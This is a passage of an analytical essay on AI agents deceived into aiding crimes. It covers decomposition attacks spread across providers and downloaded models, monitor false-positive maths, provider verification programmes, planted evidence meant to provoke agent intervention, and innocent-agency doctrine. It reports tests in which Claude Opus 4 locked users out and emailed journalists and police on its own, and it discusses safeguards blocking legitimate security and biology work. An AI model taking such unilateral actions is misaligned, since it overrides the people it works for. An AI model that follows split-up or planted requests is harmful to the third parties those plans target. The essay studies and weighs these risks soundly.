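The burden of this access falls mostly on small operators. Individuals can apply only for the lowest tier, which covers defensive work and bug bounties but not penetration testing for clients. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation or similar proof needs a business registration at least a year old, two certified testers and recent evidence of client work. Anthropic aims to decide these applications within two weeks, but high demand is slowing reviews. It also requires participants to let it keep their data, with limited exceptions, and a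 tester's data may describe flaws that a client hasn't fixed yet.

Requiring permission from the target of an action doesn't work for steps that have no target. For example, nobody can sensibly require a homeowner's approval for the hire of a van that might later be used to burgle their house.

### Control over how people use the answers

Someone deceiving an AI agent can combine only the outputs they receive. Anthropic's programme applies this idea to security firms that use Claude for clients. With separate approval, a firm can offer a managed service in which its own staff run the model and review the finished work. The client never prompts Claude or sees its raw output, so a client collecting pieces of an attack has to get each piece past the firm's reviewers.

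Software can impose a similar restriction by running code in a sandbox and returning only the result. That may be enough for someone who wants to know whether a file contains a virus, but a programmer usually needs the code itself to inspect, change and reuse it. Human review also takes time and exposes the client's material to more people, so it isn't worthwhile for most everyday requests.

### Several providers and downloaded models

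A deceiver can split a plan across companies, leaving each with only part of the record. *Papers at the Front Door* (Avis, 2026) describes the security firm CrowdStrike's findings on attacks against South Korean banks. The attacker had combined ARTEX, a free open-source hacking tool, with commercial models including Anthropic's Claude Code. None of the model providers would have had a record of the whole operation. CrowdStrike could reconstruct it because the attacker had left his folders open on the internet.

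Providers share some information. Anthropic passed intelligence from its September cases to authorities and industry partners where it thought this appropriate, which can help another company recognise a group that somebody has already caught. To detect a divided plan while it is under way, companies would have to compare records of people whom nobody has caught doing anything. They would need a common way to identify users, which would make it easier to gather a person's private questions from every service. One company's false alarm could also lock an honest user out of every service.

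Information sharing cannot cover a model that runs on the user's own machine. In Sun and colleagues' experiments, the attacker used a downloaded model with its refusals removed to plan each task and assemble the answers. The hosted service received only the requests for the pieces. Nobody outside can require identification for the local work, log it or ban the user from doing it.

A service can still monitor requests for work that the local model can't do. Sun and colleagues' description of their screening implies that the local model completed none of the 491 tasks alone, so its user still needed the hosted service for working code. Better downloadable models will reduce that need, and once a local model can do the whole task, the service will have no requests to monitor. The remaining checks will then fall to people outside the AI service, such as a locksmith who asks for proof of residence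 before opening a door.

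## Deciding what to do with a suspicion

Suppose agents carry out a million tasks, and 100 of them serve harmful plans. A monitor reads every trace with 94% recall and a 10% false-positive rate, about what Pramod and colleagues measured for their action monitor on decomposition attacks. It would flag 94 of the harmful tasks and about 99,990 harmless ones, so fewer than one in a thousand flags would be correct.

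A stricter monitor, with 50% recall and a 0.1% false-positive rate, misses half of the harmful tasks but flags only about 1,000 harmless ones. About one flag in twenty is then right. If $\pi$ is the share of tasks that are harmful, $r$ the recall and $f$ the false-positive rate,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}.$$

When harm is this rare, the false-positive rate matters much more than recall. Doubling the stricter monitor's recall to 100% would raise its precision from about 5% to 9%, but cutting its false-positive rate to 0.01% would raise precision to 33%. If a reviewer needs five minutes per flag, reviewing the first monitor's flags would take more than 8,300 hours, and reviewing the stricter monitor's would take about 88.

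A flag that is usually wrong can still justify a mild response. Let $p$ be the probability that the plan is harmful, $B$ the damage that a response would prevent if it is, and $C$ the cost of the response to an honest user. The response is worthwhile when $pB > (1-p)C$, or

$$p > \frac{C}{B + C}.$$

Suppose a burglary does $10,000 of damage. A question that costs a family $1 of their time is worth asking if the probability is above 0.01%. Holding the locksmith booking for a day, at a cost of $200, needs about 2%. Suspending the family's account in the week of their move, at a cost of $2,000, needs about 17%. A flag from the stricter monitor therefore justifies a question or a delay but not a suspension, and a flag from the first monitor justifies only the question. (All these costs are invented, and they assume that each response would actually stop the burglar.)

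Asking the question also improves the evidence. Suppose the agent asks everyone the stricter monitor flags to confirm the key handover with the letting agent, the check that 90% of families and 5% of burglars would pass. About 100 honest users and 47 burglars would fail, so about one in three of those still under suspicion would be a burglar. That is above the threshold for suspension, but two-thirds of the suspended users would still be honest, which is a good reason to have a person review the cases first.

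### From a question to a police report

| Response | Evidence it needs | Who can take it | Cost of a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask a question | A gap or mismatch in the story | Agent | A little of an honest person's time |
| Do the safe part | One part that is clearly riskier than the rest | Agent, or a developer that switches to a weaker model | Unfinished or poorer work |
| Require proof of permission | A step that affects someone else's property or systems | Agent or deployer | Delay, and no help for honest people without paperwork |
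| Hold the irreversible step | An unresolved contradiction | Agent or deployer | A missed deadline |
| Refuse | A probable harmful plan, or a less probable one with catastrophic results | Agent, deployer or developer | An honest user has to go elsewhere |
| Send to human review | A suspicion that automatic checks can't settle | Deployer or developer | A stranger reads private messages |
| Suspend the account | A violation that a person has confirmed | Deployer or developer | Loss of the account and the unrelated work in it |
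| Notify victims or authorities | A specific, credible danger to somebody | Deployer or developer | Police investigate an innocent person |

An agent that explains its doubts when it asks a question can show a deceiver which story would satisfy it. In the bulk-mail case, the agent objected that the people on the list had never signed up for the site, and the operator then claimed that they had. It is safer for the agent to ask for evidence it can check before explaining what seems wrong.

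Doing only the safe part of a task works well when one step carries most of the danger. A developer can do something similar across a whole service. When a classifier detects a restricted biology request to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, the service sends the request to Opus 5, which knows less biology. OpenAI announced in October 2026 that ChatGPT would share information more conservatively when a user's recent chats show warning signs of violence, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026). Doing only the safe part works less well against a decomposition attack, because the deceiver has designed every part to look safe and may collect most of the plan from the parts the agent completes.

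An early flag comes too soon to punish anyone but leaves time to check, so the best response is often to pause the step. The deployer can also require approval for certain tools, such as the one that books locksmiths, so that the pause doesn't depend on the agent's judgement.

Refusal stops only this agent's part in the plan. It may still be the right response, even at a low probability, if the harm would be catastrophic, because a very large $B$ pushes the threshold towards zero. It can also prompt a reviewer to look at the account.

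Human reviewers can see things that the agent can't, such as the customer's other sessions, and can phone someone. But more than 99.9% of the first monitor's flags are false alarms, so reviewers could easily get bored and miss a real one. OpenAI says its reviewers judge context that automated systems may miss, and then dismiss the flag, escalate it for closer review or find a violation. For a bannable offence, OpenAI may disable the account, ban the user's other accounts and try to stop the user from opening new ones, though users can appeal.

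Suspension is easy to evade. The operator of the covert biology platform returned within days. Suspension can also punish the wrong person. In one of Anthropic's September cases, criminals stole a victim's API key (a code that lets software use the model) and used it to attack other organisations for about three weeks. The attacks would have appeared to come from the victim's account. The key had to be disabled, but its owner needed a warning rather than a ban, which would have harmed them a second time.

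A warning to a possible victim needs less evidence than a report to the police, because it doesn't have to name a suspect. A removals firm, for example, could tell a householder that somebody has booked a locksmith for their address. If the booking is genuine, the householder can say so.

### When a company decides whether to call the police

In June 2025 an automated system at OpenAI flagged a ChatGPT account whose user had described scenes of gun violence. The Decoder reports that about a dozen employees discussed alerting the Canadian police, but management decided against it. In a letter to a Canadian minister, OpenAI says it banned the account but found no "credible and imminent planning", which was its threshold for a referral. In February 2026 the user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia.

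This case shows that a suspicion can pass through automatic detection and human review, lead to a suspension, and still leave the most difficult decision open. The user did not split up a plan or invent a cover story, so the agent was not an unwitting instrument in that sense. The user still had access after the ban through a second account, which investigators found later. Engadget's *OpenAI will notify authorities of credible threats* reports that OpenAI then promised to tell the police about credible threats even when the user names no target or time.

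OpenAI says it made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026. Bot Mutiny points out that the company gives no breakdown, so outsiders can't tell how many of the referrals concerned real dangers. Anthropic also voluntarily reported two conversations to the police within six weeks, one of them over an alleged threat to its chief executive, according to Brinsa (2026) in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*. He criticises Anthropic for not publishing its threshold for reporting.

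With a lower threshold, companies would report more people like the Tumbler Ridge user, but also more people who were writing fiction or venting anger. In *오픈AI의 총기폭력 계정 정지, 신고는 안 했는데⋯*, the South Korean lawyer 정 (2026) emphasises that nobody has established that a report in June 2025 would have prevented the killings eight months later. He advises companies to settle in advance who decides whether to report and how to weigh the detail of a threat, the identity of its target and its timing, and to keep a record of each decision that nobody can alter afterwards.

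### Verified access for security and biology professionals

A service can spare some honest people these responses by checking users before they start work, because tasks from verified users are less likely to be harmful. Suppose only 10 in a million of their tasks are harmful. The stricter monitor catches five of those and still flags about 1,000 harmless tasks, so one flag in 200 is right instead of one in 20. A developer can then reasonably relax its safeguards for these users.

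Since October 2026 Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program has had three tiers:

- **Defense Access** covers work such as malware analysis and checking whether reported flaws are real. Anthropic aims to decide applications in two days.
- **Red Team Access** covers authorised penetration testing and writing attack code. An organisation can enrol up to 75 people and has to confirm that it runs background checks and controls their devices.
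- **Specialized Access** covers tests of critical systems such as power grids, for up to 25 people. Anthropic reviews each application with the US government.

All tiers prohibit extortion, denial-of-service attacks and any request with a stated malicious intent, though someone practising deception is unlikely to state one. According to an earlier version of the programme's page, also from October, Anthropic might turn down an organisation if, for example, its customers are mainly military, intelligence or police agencies, or if somebody could compel it to share its access. By default, people at Anthropic review the automated flags that participants trigger.

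OpenAI now calls its Trusted Access for Cyber programme Daybreak. Its Blue tier reduces refusals for defensive work, and its Red tier adds penetration testing and specialised cyber models. Individuals can apply only for Blue, and they must verify their identity and sign in with a physical security key. Approved users keep the ordinary safeguards until someone switches Daybreak on. Blue users also get these safeguards on the newest models, including GPT-6.2 Astra.

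Through its narrower *Fairwind Program*, Google DeepMind gives selected defenders, such as governments and hospitals, early access to cyber models after background checks on each organisation. Partners may give access only to their own security teams and must track how employees use it.

The biology programmes are newer. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) links to a Life Sciences Verification Program, which offers approved professionals Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with more permissive safeguards. Anthropic has been working with the US government to set up access to its Mythos models for this field. OpenAI offers vetted organisations two routes to access. *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* covers its general models, and *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) describes a specialised model that has been open to eligible organisations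 worldwide since September.

These checks establish who somebody is and what they have done, but not what they will do next. One of the criminals in Anthropic's September report claimed to have collected bug bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies they had broken into and extorted. Anthropic's programme invites bug bounty hunters to apply and asks them to make their bounty profiles public, but a genuine record of those payments would not have exposed this person.

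Attackers can also gain access with stolen credentials. From 15 December 2026, Anthropic will no longer allow long-lived API keys in Defense Access, which should make a theft like the three-week one harder to exploit.

### Legitimate work that safeguards block

Security researchers complained in April 2026 that Claude Code was blocking their work. One of them, Tim Becker, got the same error whenever he tried to resume sessions in which he was developing attack code (PiunikaWeb, 2026). If the safeguard flagged anything earlier in a conversation, it could reject even a simple follow-up, and the researcher had to start again.

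Anthropic deliberately blocked far more in biology. It launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked because it judged that the model could significantly help someone make a biological weapon. The restriction also affected people who wanted to understand a laboratory result or a symptom. In August 2026, a retrained classifier cut the number of biology requests sent to the weaker model by about 85%. Requests involving professional work in virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model.

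Some of the remaining false alarms are also intentional. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block a "safety margin" of requests that are probably harmless but are close to dangerous ones, and it made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. The threshold formula supports such a margin when the possible harm is enormous, but we can't use it to determine how large the margin should be because nobody knows $p$ or $B$ for biological weapons with much precision.

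Kelly, writing for the software vendor Waxell, reports a similar improvement in security work. Anthropic told Claude Code users to expect about 60% fewer interruptions per session from Fable 5.1's cyber safeguards than from Fable 5's. Kelly treats this as a 60% cut in false positives, but part of the drop may come from a rule change, since users no longer need an exception to have Fable 5.1 look for software flaws.

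OpenAI warns that its systems may block, slow or reroute requests even from approved Daybreak users. It also removed some individuals' access after finding a technical error in its verification process, then apologised and invited them to reapply, with no guarantee of approval. Support staff can't override a failed verification or explain the checks behind it, so mistakes are hard to correct.

*I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* describes a better experience. Anthropic approved a security practitioner's application within days, though the practitioner then suspected that the remaining ban on writing ransomware was not strictly enforced.

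OpenAI acknowledges in its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* that its standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some researchers with beneficial aims. Neither company has published the share of honest professional tasks that its safeguards block, so a fall of 60% or 85% could leave very few tasks blocked or a great many, depending on where it started.

### Should an agent report its user?

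So far, people at a company have made the most serious decisions, but an agent with an email account could also contact the police itself, or act against the user by locking an account or deleting files. Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 describes tests in which the model was given a command line and told to act boldly. It often responded to apparent serious wrongdoing by locking users out of systems or emailing journalists and law enforcement.

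The argument for letting agents do this is that it could prevent harm. The agent may be the only witness to a plan, and it is there before the locksmith opens the door, whereas a reviewer may not see the trace until the next day. If the deployer is the deceiver, as with the dating apps, reporting a concern to the deployer achieves nothing. When the agent runs on a downloaded model, no developer is watching. Most people would expect a human assistant who discovered a burglary in progress to call the police, and it seems odd to expect less of an agent with the same evidence.

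But the agent rarely has the same evidence. A human assistant knows the employer, can look around the house and can ask a colleague, while the agent usually has only the trace. Even the stricter monitor would wrongly flag twenty people for each deceiver it caught. Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes, so a pattern that one person might misread once could lead to thousands of identical reports to the police.

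Privacy is a separate objection to reporting users, and it would hold even if the agent's suspicions were usually right. People ask AI systems about drugs, violent partners and their own worst thoughts, partly because nobody else is listening. If they expect the agent to report them, some will stop asking, including people who need help. A careful deceiver would switch to a downloaded model that doesn't report users.

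In Claude's Constitution, Askell and colleagues accept that a model might in principle be right to report severe misconduct to outsiders after exhausting other options. For now, they want Claude to basically rule out such reports unless authorised, because they don't think its judgement is good enough, mistakes could be serious, and society has no arrangements for dealing with reports from AIs. Claude can still object or decline to take part.

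This seems the better position at present, provided the agent has somewhere to send a concern. A deployer or developer can give it a channel to human reviewers, who can look at other sessions and decide whether to go further. The Tumbler Ridge case is a fair objection to relying on reviewers, because people did review the account and chose not to call the police. Still, that dispute was about the threshold for calling them, which a company can change and explain, whereas nobody could do so if each agent set its own.

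### Evidence planted to provoke the agent

A deceiver can also want the agent to become suspicious. Suppose a woman is leaving a violent husband. She asks a removals firm's AI agent to find an afternoon when he will be out, hire a van and book a locksmith for her new flat. Her husband, who can read their shared email account, adds a message that makes her look like part of a burglary gang. If the agent then cancelled her van or called the police, it would be unwittingly carrying out his plan.

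He may not need access to the account, because the assistant reads incoming email and anyone can plant false evidence by emailing it. This is much like a prompt injection, but the message only needs to contain false claims that would lead a conscientious agent to intervene. Since it needs no instructions, a monitor looking for hidden commands would find none.

Even damning evidence proves less when it could have been faked. Suppose that half of the 100 harmful tasks in the million contain what looks like a confession, and that somebody is framing one honest user in 100,000. That gives 50 real confessions and about 10 fake ones, so one in six of the apparent culprits is innocent. If people learn that agents call the police, framing becomes more useful. If it became five times as common, half of the apparent culprits would be innocent, but the confessions would look just as convincing.

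The agent can therefore look for a response that does little damage whichever story is true. It could pause before booking the locksmith and tell a reviewer what it has seen, including where each piece of evidence came from. The reviewer might notice that the incriminating message arrived after the woman had booked the van, and could call her on the number in her original contract. But she may have only one afternoon to leave, so a pause of a few hours could do as much harm as a cancellation. The reviewer therefore has to answer within minutes, which is possible only if the monitor isn't sending them 100,000 other flags.

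## The deceiver's responsibility, and whether the agent shares it

If the husband's forged message led the agent to cancel his wife's van, most people would blame him, even though the agent cancelled it. Criminal law handles similar cases between people under the doctrine of innocent agency, which treats someone who uses an unknowing person to commit a crime as the perpetrator.

### The killing of Kim Jong-nam

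On 13 February 2017, two women smeared VX, a banned chemical weapon, on the face of Kim Jong-nam at Kuala Lumpur airport. Kim, the half-brother of North Korea's leader, died within two hours. According to DW's *Kim Jong Nam murder trial* (2019), the women, Siti Aisyah and Doan Thi Huong, said North Korean spies had tricked them into believing they were playing a prank for a reality television show. Their lawyers said both had already played harmless pranks on strangers for the men who recruited them. If so, the attack looked to the women like the earlier pranks and differed only in the use of VX.

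Four North Korean suspects had left the country that morning, so only the women stood trial. In August 2018, before they had given evidence, the judge ruled that they had a case to answer. Euronews' *Trial to proceed for women accused of assassinating Kim Jong Un's brother* (2018) reports that the prank story did not persuade him. He inferred an intention to kill because the women had aimed for the eyes, where VX penetrates faster, and then hurried to separate washrooms. One of Huong's lawyers drew the opposite conclusion from the security footage, in which she seemed to touch her hair before washing her hands. Bernama's *Kim Jong-nam murder* (2018) reports that the judge also considered the four men part of the chain that led to the murder, although they had not "lifted a finger" against Kim.

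The trial never reached a verdict on the murder charges. In March 2019 the prosecution dropped the charge against Aisyah without giving a reason. DW's *Indonesian freed in Kim Jong Nam murder trial* (2019) points out that this is not an acquittal. Three weeks later Huong pleaded guilty to "voluntarily causing hurt by dangerous weapons or means". UPI (2019) reports that the offence carried up to ten years in prison and that she received three years and four months, counted from her arrest.

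Diplomacy seems to explain both outcomes better than any new evidence does. The Lowy Institute notes that Malaysia's attorney-general cited "the good relations" with Indonesia in explaining the decision on Aisyah, and that Huong's reduced charge followed pleas from the Vietnamese government. So no court finally decided whether the women knew what they were doing. If they didn't, the men who recruited them committed murder through them. The men would be just as guilty if the women did know, but then the women would be murderers too.

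### The rule in two legal codes

Many American states have drawn on the Model Penal Code as a template. Its section 2.06(2)(a) makes a person accountable for a crime if he has the state of mind that the crime requires and "causes an innocent or irresponsible person to engage in such conduct". The Pennsylvania General Assembly's *Liability for conduct of another; complicity* uses the same wording. Colorado's statute, in Justia's *2018 Colorado Revised Statutes* (2018), specifies that an innocent person can be someone who is unaware that the conduct is criminal.

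A person causes an intermediary's conduct only if the intermediary acted because that person manipulated or otherwise used them, according to the textbook passage *§ 30.09 Model Penal Code*. Benefiting from the conduct is not enough. The required state of mind varies with the crime. Someone who lends a car to an insane person he knows to be a wild driver can be guilty of reckless endangerment, but not if he did not know how that person drove.

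Section 25(1) of the German Criminal Code, in the Federal Ministry of Justice's English translation, punishes as an offender anyone who commits an offence "themselves or through another". Germany needs this rule because abetting, under section 26, means inducing someone to intentionally commit an unlawful act, and under section 16, a person who is unaware of a fact that forms part of the offence lacks intention. If the women in Kuala Lumpur didn't know about the poison, a German court would find no intentional killing for the men to have abetted, but it could convict the men of the killing itself under section 25.

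### Hallevy's argument for applying the rule to AI

*The Criminal Liability of Artificial Intelligence Entities* (Hallevy, 2010) proposed three models of liability for crimes involving AI. One of them, "perpetration-via-another", treats the AI as having no human attributes and as "a mere innocent agent", in the words of Bar News' *Machina Sapiens Criminalis*. This model can be applied to a deceived AI agent.

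1. Someone who has the required state of mind and causes an innocent intermediary to carry out a crime is its perpetrator.
2. An intermediary is innocent if it is incapable of guilt, as a small child is, or if it doesn't know the facts that make the act criminal.
3. An AI agent is incapable of guilt, and a deceived one doesn't know the facts either.
4. The deceiver has the required state of mind and causes the agent's conduct by giving it the task under a false story.
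5. The deceiver is therefore the perpetrator.

The law's wording is an obstacle to the first premise. The American rule requires an innocent "person", and the Code's definition, reproduced in Open Casebook's *Appendix*, mentions natural persons, corporations and unincorporated associations. A court would have to stretch the word to cover software, and courts are usually reluctant to stretch criminal statutes. The German phrase "through another" is less explicit, but the sections around it are clearly about people.

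The third premise is stronger because it gives two separate reasons for innocence. Even someone who thinks an AI could be guilty of a crime can accept that a deceived AI lacks the facts. Ignorance is harder to establish when the agent may have recognised the harm and continued anyway, as Claude did in some of the dating-app exchanges.

Australian federal law avoids that difficulty. A prosecutor must prove that the defendant procured the conduct, but not that the intermediary was innocent, according to the Attorney-General's Department's practitioner guide *Innocent agency*. If the same rule covered AI, a court could convict the deceiver without deciding what the model had recognised.

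The Australian rule also applies to plans split into steps. In the guide's example, a man posts a fraudulent order for goods and sends an unwitting helper to collect them. Neither has done everything the offence requires, but the court combines their conduct and treats the offence as the man's. The burglar likewise gains no legal advantage by having an agent book the locksmith and then walking through the door himself. The locksmith is also an innocent intermediary, and because he is human, the ordinary doctrine covers him without being extended.

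### Is an AI agent just a tool?

One objection is that this doctrine is unnecessary for machines. A burglar who forces a door with a crowbar has committed the burglary himself, and a court doesn't have to decide whether the crowbar was innocent. *Modes of Liability for AI-Enabled Crimes in International Criminal Law* (Coco, 2026) reports that lawyers widely regard AI as a tool, and that even the most advanced autonomous weapons still count legally as means of warfare. Hallevy accepts a version of this in *I, Robot- I, Criminal*, where he writes that robots used as mere tools were no different from screwdrivers, and that the problem began when they became thinking machines.

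The objection seems right for steps the deceiver specified, and it also removes the difficulty with the word "person". If the agent is a tool, booking the locksmith is the burglar's own act.

Unlike a crowbar, though, an AI agent can make some of the choices in a crime. In the GTG-1002 campaign, Claude found the flaws to exploit, and people approved the attacks. Another deceiver might let the agent choose the targets too, and never check what it chose. If the agent's choices are enough like a person's, they could affect who counts as having caused the harm. Capps describes a general limit in the common law, which the legal scholar Sanford Kadish set out in 1985. When a result comes about through another agent's voluntary action, the person who set things in motion has not committed the crime himself and is normally an accomplice instead.

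If an AI agent's choice counted as a voluntary action of this kind, the deceiver might escape conviction. He wouldn't be the perpetrator, because the agent's choice came between him and the harm, and he couldn't be an accomplice, because nobody else was guilty of the crime. That would be absurd, since deceivers could protect themselves by giving the agent more freedom.

Innocent agency closes this gap because an unknowing intermediary's act doesn't count as a free choice to commit the crime. In *Michael*, an English case from 1840, a mother gave her baby's nurse a vial of poison and said it was medicine. The nurse didn't use it, but her five-year-old son found the vial and gave the baby a fatal dose. The court treated the boy's act as the mother's, so she was guilty of murder even though she hadn't planned to involve him.

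### When the agent chooses the victim

In *Michael*, the mother did not expect the person who gave the poison, but the victim and the harm were the ones she intended. An AI agent may also choose the victim and the harm.

Suppose a man tells an agent that a retailer has hired him to test its security. He asks the agent to get customer records as proof that an outsider could, but he plans to sell them. He doesn't specify how to get into the network or whose records to take.

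The Model Penal Code distinguishes four states of mind. For a harmful result, a person acts purposely if causing it is his conscious object, and knowingly if he is aware that it is practically certain. He acts recklessly if he consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk, and negligently if he should have been aware of such a risk. Under Section 2.03, a harm that differs from the one intended still counts if the only difference is who or what suffers it, or if it is of the same kind and not too remote or accidental.

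| What the agent does | Relation to the man's plan | His likely position |
|---|---|---|
| Copies the records of 10,000 people he has never heard of | He wanted records and left the choice open | He acted purposely |
| Confuses the retailer with a firm of a similar name | The same harm to a different victim | His purpose still counts |
| Breaks into a supplier's network to reach the retailer | The same kind of harm, by a route he didn't specify | His purpose probably still counts |
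| Crashes the supplier's server, which a hospital also uses, and a patient dies | A different kind of harm | It depends on what he knew or should have known about the risk |

The agent's freedom therefore makes little difference in the first three rows. If someone delegates the choice of victims, their plan includes whichever victims the agent chooses. Coco gives a military example in which a specialist corrupts an enemy's targeting data so that its weapons mistake hospitals and shelters for military targets. The enemy's soldiers unknowingly launch the strikes. The specialist wants civilian deaths, and it would be no defence that the system had picked the building.

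Responsibility for the hospital death is much harder to assign. The man didn't want it and is unlikely to have been practically certain it would happen, so he probably isn't a murderer in the ordinary sense. He may be guilty of a lesser homicide if he realised that an agent loose on live networks could disable an important system and went ahead anyway. His cover story counts against him because inventing the owner's permission removed a reason for the agent to hold back, and he knew the agent was acting on a false belief about what it was allowed to touch.

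Proof of what the deceiver foresaw would often come from the agent's trace. If he approved each target, as the GTG-1002 operators approved attacks, he can hardly say that he didn't foresee the attacks. If he started the agent and never checked on it, a prosecutor would have to show that he knew what such agents tend to do, as with the man who lent his car to a wild driver. This gives deceivers some reason to supervise less, although a person who deliberately ignores an obvious risk can still be reckless.

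Coco describes a similar dispute in international criminal law. Some scholars would hold a person responsible for a result that he knows "will occur in the ordinary course of events", such as the predictable failure of an AI system outside the environment it was trained for. Hallevy's second model, natural-probable-consequence liability, also seems suited to harms that nobody planned. Extending liability this way would make it easier to convict deceivers of unplanned harms, but would weaken the link between punishment and intent.

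Some harms will still be impossible for a reasonable person to foresee. The man in the example remains guilty of the theft he planned, but perhaps nobody is criminally responsible for the unforeseeable harms.

### Could the agent share the blame?

The removals firm's assistant has the customer's contract, which lists one address, in its context. When the burglar asks it to book a locksmith for a different address, it does so without comparing the two. We might blame a human clerk a little for doing the same. Philosophers and courts have several ways of thinking about people who should have known better.

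Holly Smith's *Culpable Ignorance* (1983) separates the harmful act from an earlier failure that left the person ignorant. For example, a doctor harms a baby with a standard treatment because he hasn't read a journal article that showed its dangers. The doctor believes he is helping, so if he is to blame, it must be partly because he neglected his reading. Smith asks whether he is to blame for the treatment too, or only for the neglect.

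In the assistant's case, an earlier act to blame is hard to find. It didn't decide to skip the comparison the way a doctor decides to leave a journal unopened, and if it started the session afresh, it had no earlier opportunity to prepare better. The earlier acts were those of people, such as the developer who trained it and the deployer who wrote its instructions. Smith's approach therefore seems to move the question of blame away from the agent.

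In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), the US Supreme Court held that a defendant is wilfully blind if it believes there is a high probability that a fact exists and takes deliberate steps to avoid learning of it, so carelessness is not enough. The company in that case had copied a rival's deep fryer, then asked a lawyer to check for patents without telling him about the copying. Under a related rule in the Model Penal Code, a person who is aware of a high probability that a fact exists counts as knowing it, unless they actually believe that it doesn't exist.

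An assistant that merely overlooked the second address meets neither of the Court's conditions. The agent in the bulk-mail case came closer, since it objected to the plan before accepting the operator's story. But it had apparently been persuaded, and it didn't clearly avoid any evidence. An agent would come closer to meeting both conditions if it wrote in its reasoning that the house probably belonged to someone else and then chose not to open the contract. Even then, its written reasoning may not reflect what produced the decision.

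Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin treat complicity as a matter of degree in *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013). They argue that blame depends on how serious the wrong is, how much the person contributes, how voluntarily and knowingly they do so, and how far they share the wrongdoer's purpose. People can also be complicit if they should have known they were contributing to a wrong. That standard fits the case of the overlooked address better than wilful blindness does. The door wouldn't have opened without the assistant's booking, so the assistant contributed a lot, but it neither knew nor shared the burglar's purpose. A human clerk in the same position would be slightly complicit at most. Similarly, the fact that Claude did most of the work in GTG-1002 doesn't imply that it deserves most of the blame.

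All these ideas assume that the agent can deserve blame. Coco reports that most scholars reject criminal responsibility for AI, because criminal law requires a guilty state of mind and presumes that offenders can experience punishment. Melissaris (2023) describes Brożek and Jakubiec's stricter view that machines aren't even initially eligible for legal responsibility, because the law relies on an everyday psychological understanding of people as able to respond to duties.

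The case for blaming the machine is strongest when no human is at fault. Coco uses the term "hard AI crime" for harm that nobody can trace to a person's wrongful act, and some scholars argue that sufficiently autonomous systems should then be held responsible. This argument is weaker for a deceived agent, because the deceiver acted wrongfully. A developer may still need to retrain the model or switch it off to prevent further harm, but can do so without believing that the model deserves punishment.

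### Objective standards and the answers to them

Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, propose avoiding the question of what an AI knew. They argue that current AI agents don't have intentions in the way people do. If liability depended on intention, a company could escape it by replacing its staff with software. When an actor's intentions can't be known, the law already allows courts to presume that the actor intended the foreseeable consequences of an act, or to compare the conduct with what a reasonable person would have done.

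They also ask why the law ever uses a more forgiving test based on what someone really thought. Their main example is free speech, where people might stay silent if an honest mistake could ruin them. An AI program has no liberty to protect and doesn't become afraid to speak, so they see no reason to apply that test to it. Humans remain responsible throughout, and someone who deliberately prompts a model to defame a public figure still has a guilty intention.

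On this view, the assistant fell short if a reasonable agent with the contract in its context would have compared the addresses before booking a locksmith, and a reasonable agent probably would have. If the booking request had arrived in a fresh session without the contract, a reasonable agent would have had nothing to check the address against, and the assistant wouldn't have fallen short.

A standard of reasonable conduct would be more sensible than presuming that the agent intended the burglary. Under that presumption, the burglar could argue that the agent wasn't innocent and that he himself was only an accomplice. He couldn't argue this under the standard, because an agent can fall short of it and still be innocent of the crime.

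In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) argue that the law can treat some AI conduct as intentional without making the AI a legal person. They cite experiments in which agents kept pursuing goals and developed their own strategies, and they propose factors for deciding when a particular legal doctrine should treat such conduct as intentional. The law firm Jones Walker explains that Gervais and Nay separate legal personhood from how the law assigns intent and responsibility.

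Their approach distinguishes an agent that never noticed the address from one that noticed and carried on, a difference that a single standard of care could hide. Ayres and Balkin also limit their claim to the AI agents "we currently have", and they wrote in 2024, before agents planned and ran operations on the scale of GTG-1002. None of this makes a deceived agent guilty, because even one with real intentions would have intended only to help somebody move house.

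*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI agents should be designed to obey human laws, because they can increasingly do things that would be illegal if a person did them. This design could keep an agent from carrying out a request it understands to be criminal. It does much less against deception, because an agent that believes the burglar's story can obey every law it knows of and still book the locksmith.

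Making the agent a legal person wouldn't solve this either. In a paper excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), Shruti Rajagopalan argues that personhood is neither necessary nor sufficient. Corporations, Hindu idols and other non-human legal persons have always acted through human officeholders whom the law could find, question, prosecute and replace. An AI agent can act without such a person behind it, and giving it legal status wouldn't supply one.

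### What the lie moves and what it leaves

Someone who successfully deceives an agent is responsible for what it would have refused to do if it had known the truth, because he wanted the crime and created the ignorance that made it possible. He is also responsible for similar harm that followed from choices he left to the agent, and for other kinds of harm to the extent that he ignored the risk of them or should have seen it.

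How much responsibility other people bear depends on what they could have discovered despite the lie. If every record fitted the burglar's story, the removals firm may have done nothing wrong. But if its own contract showed a different address, the burglar's guilt doesn't excuse the firm for letting an assistant book locksmiths without checking. One party's responsibility doesn't reduce another's. Under section 29 of the German code, each party to an offence is punished according to their own guilt, whatever the guilt of the others. The firm is not a party to the burglary, because it never intended one, so any claim against it has to rest on carelessness or a specific legal duty.

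The authorities may blame whoever they can reach. In Kuala Lumpur the four men flew home, while the women spent two years or more in custody, facing a possible death sentence for most of that time. If a deceiver disappears after using an AI agent, the authorities can still reach the agent's deployer and developer. A court should hold them responsible only for what they could reasonably have prevented.

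## What deployers and developers owe

A company can reasonably be expected to prevent a harm if it could have known about it, had the power to stop it, and could have done so without an unreasonable burden. Deployers and developers differ on all three.

### Who could have known, and who could have acted

| | Deployer, such as the removals firm | Developer that hosts the model |
|---|---|---|
| What it can know | Who the customer is, what the agent is for, and which address is on the contract | Patterns across many deployers, weaknesses that appeared in testing, and accounts it has banned |
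| What it can change | The agent's tools, permissions, instructions and approval steps | The model's training, the monitors around it, and who gets access |
| What it can prevent cheaply | A booking that contradicts its own records | A trick that works on every deployer's agent |
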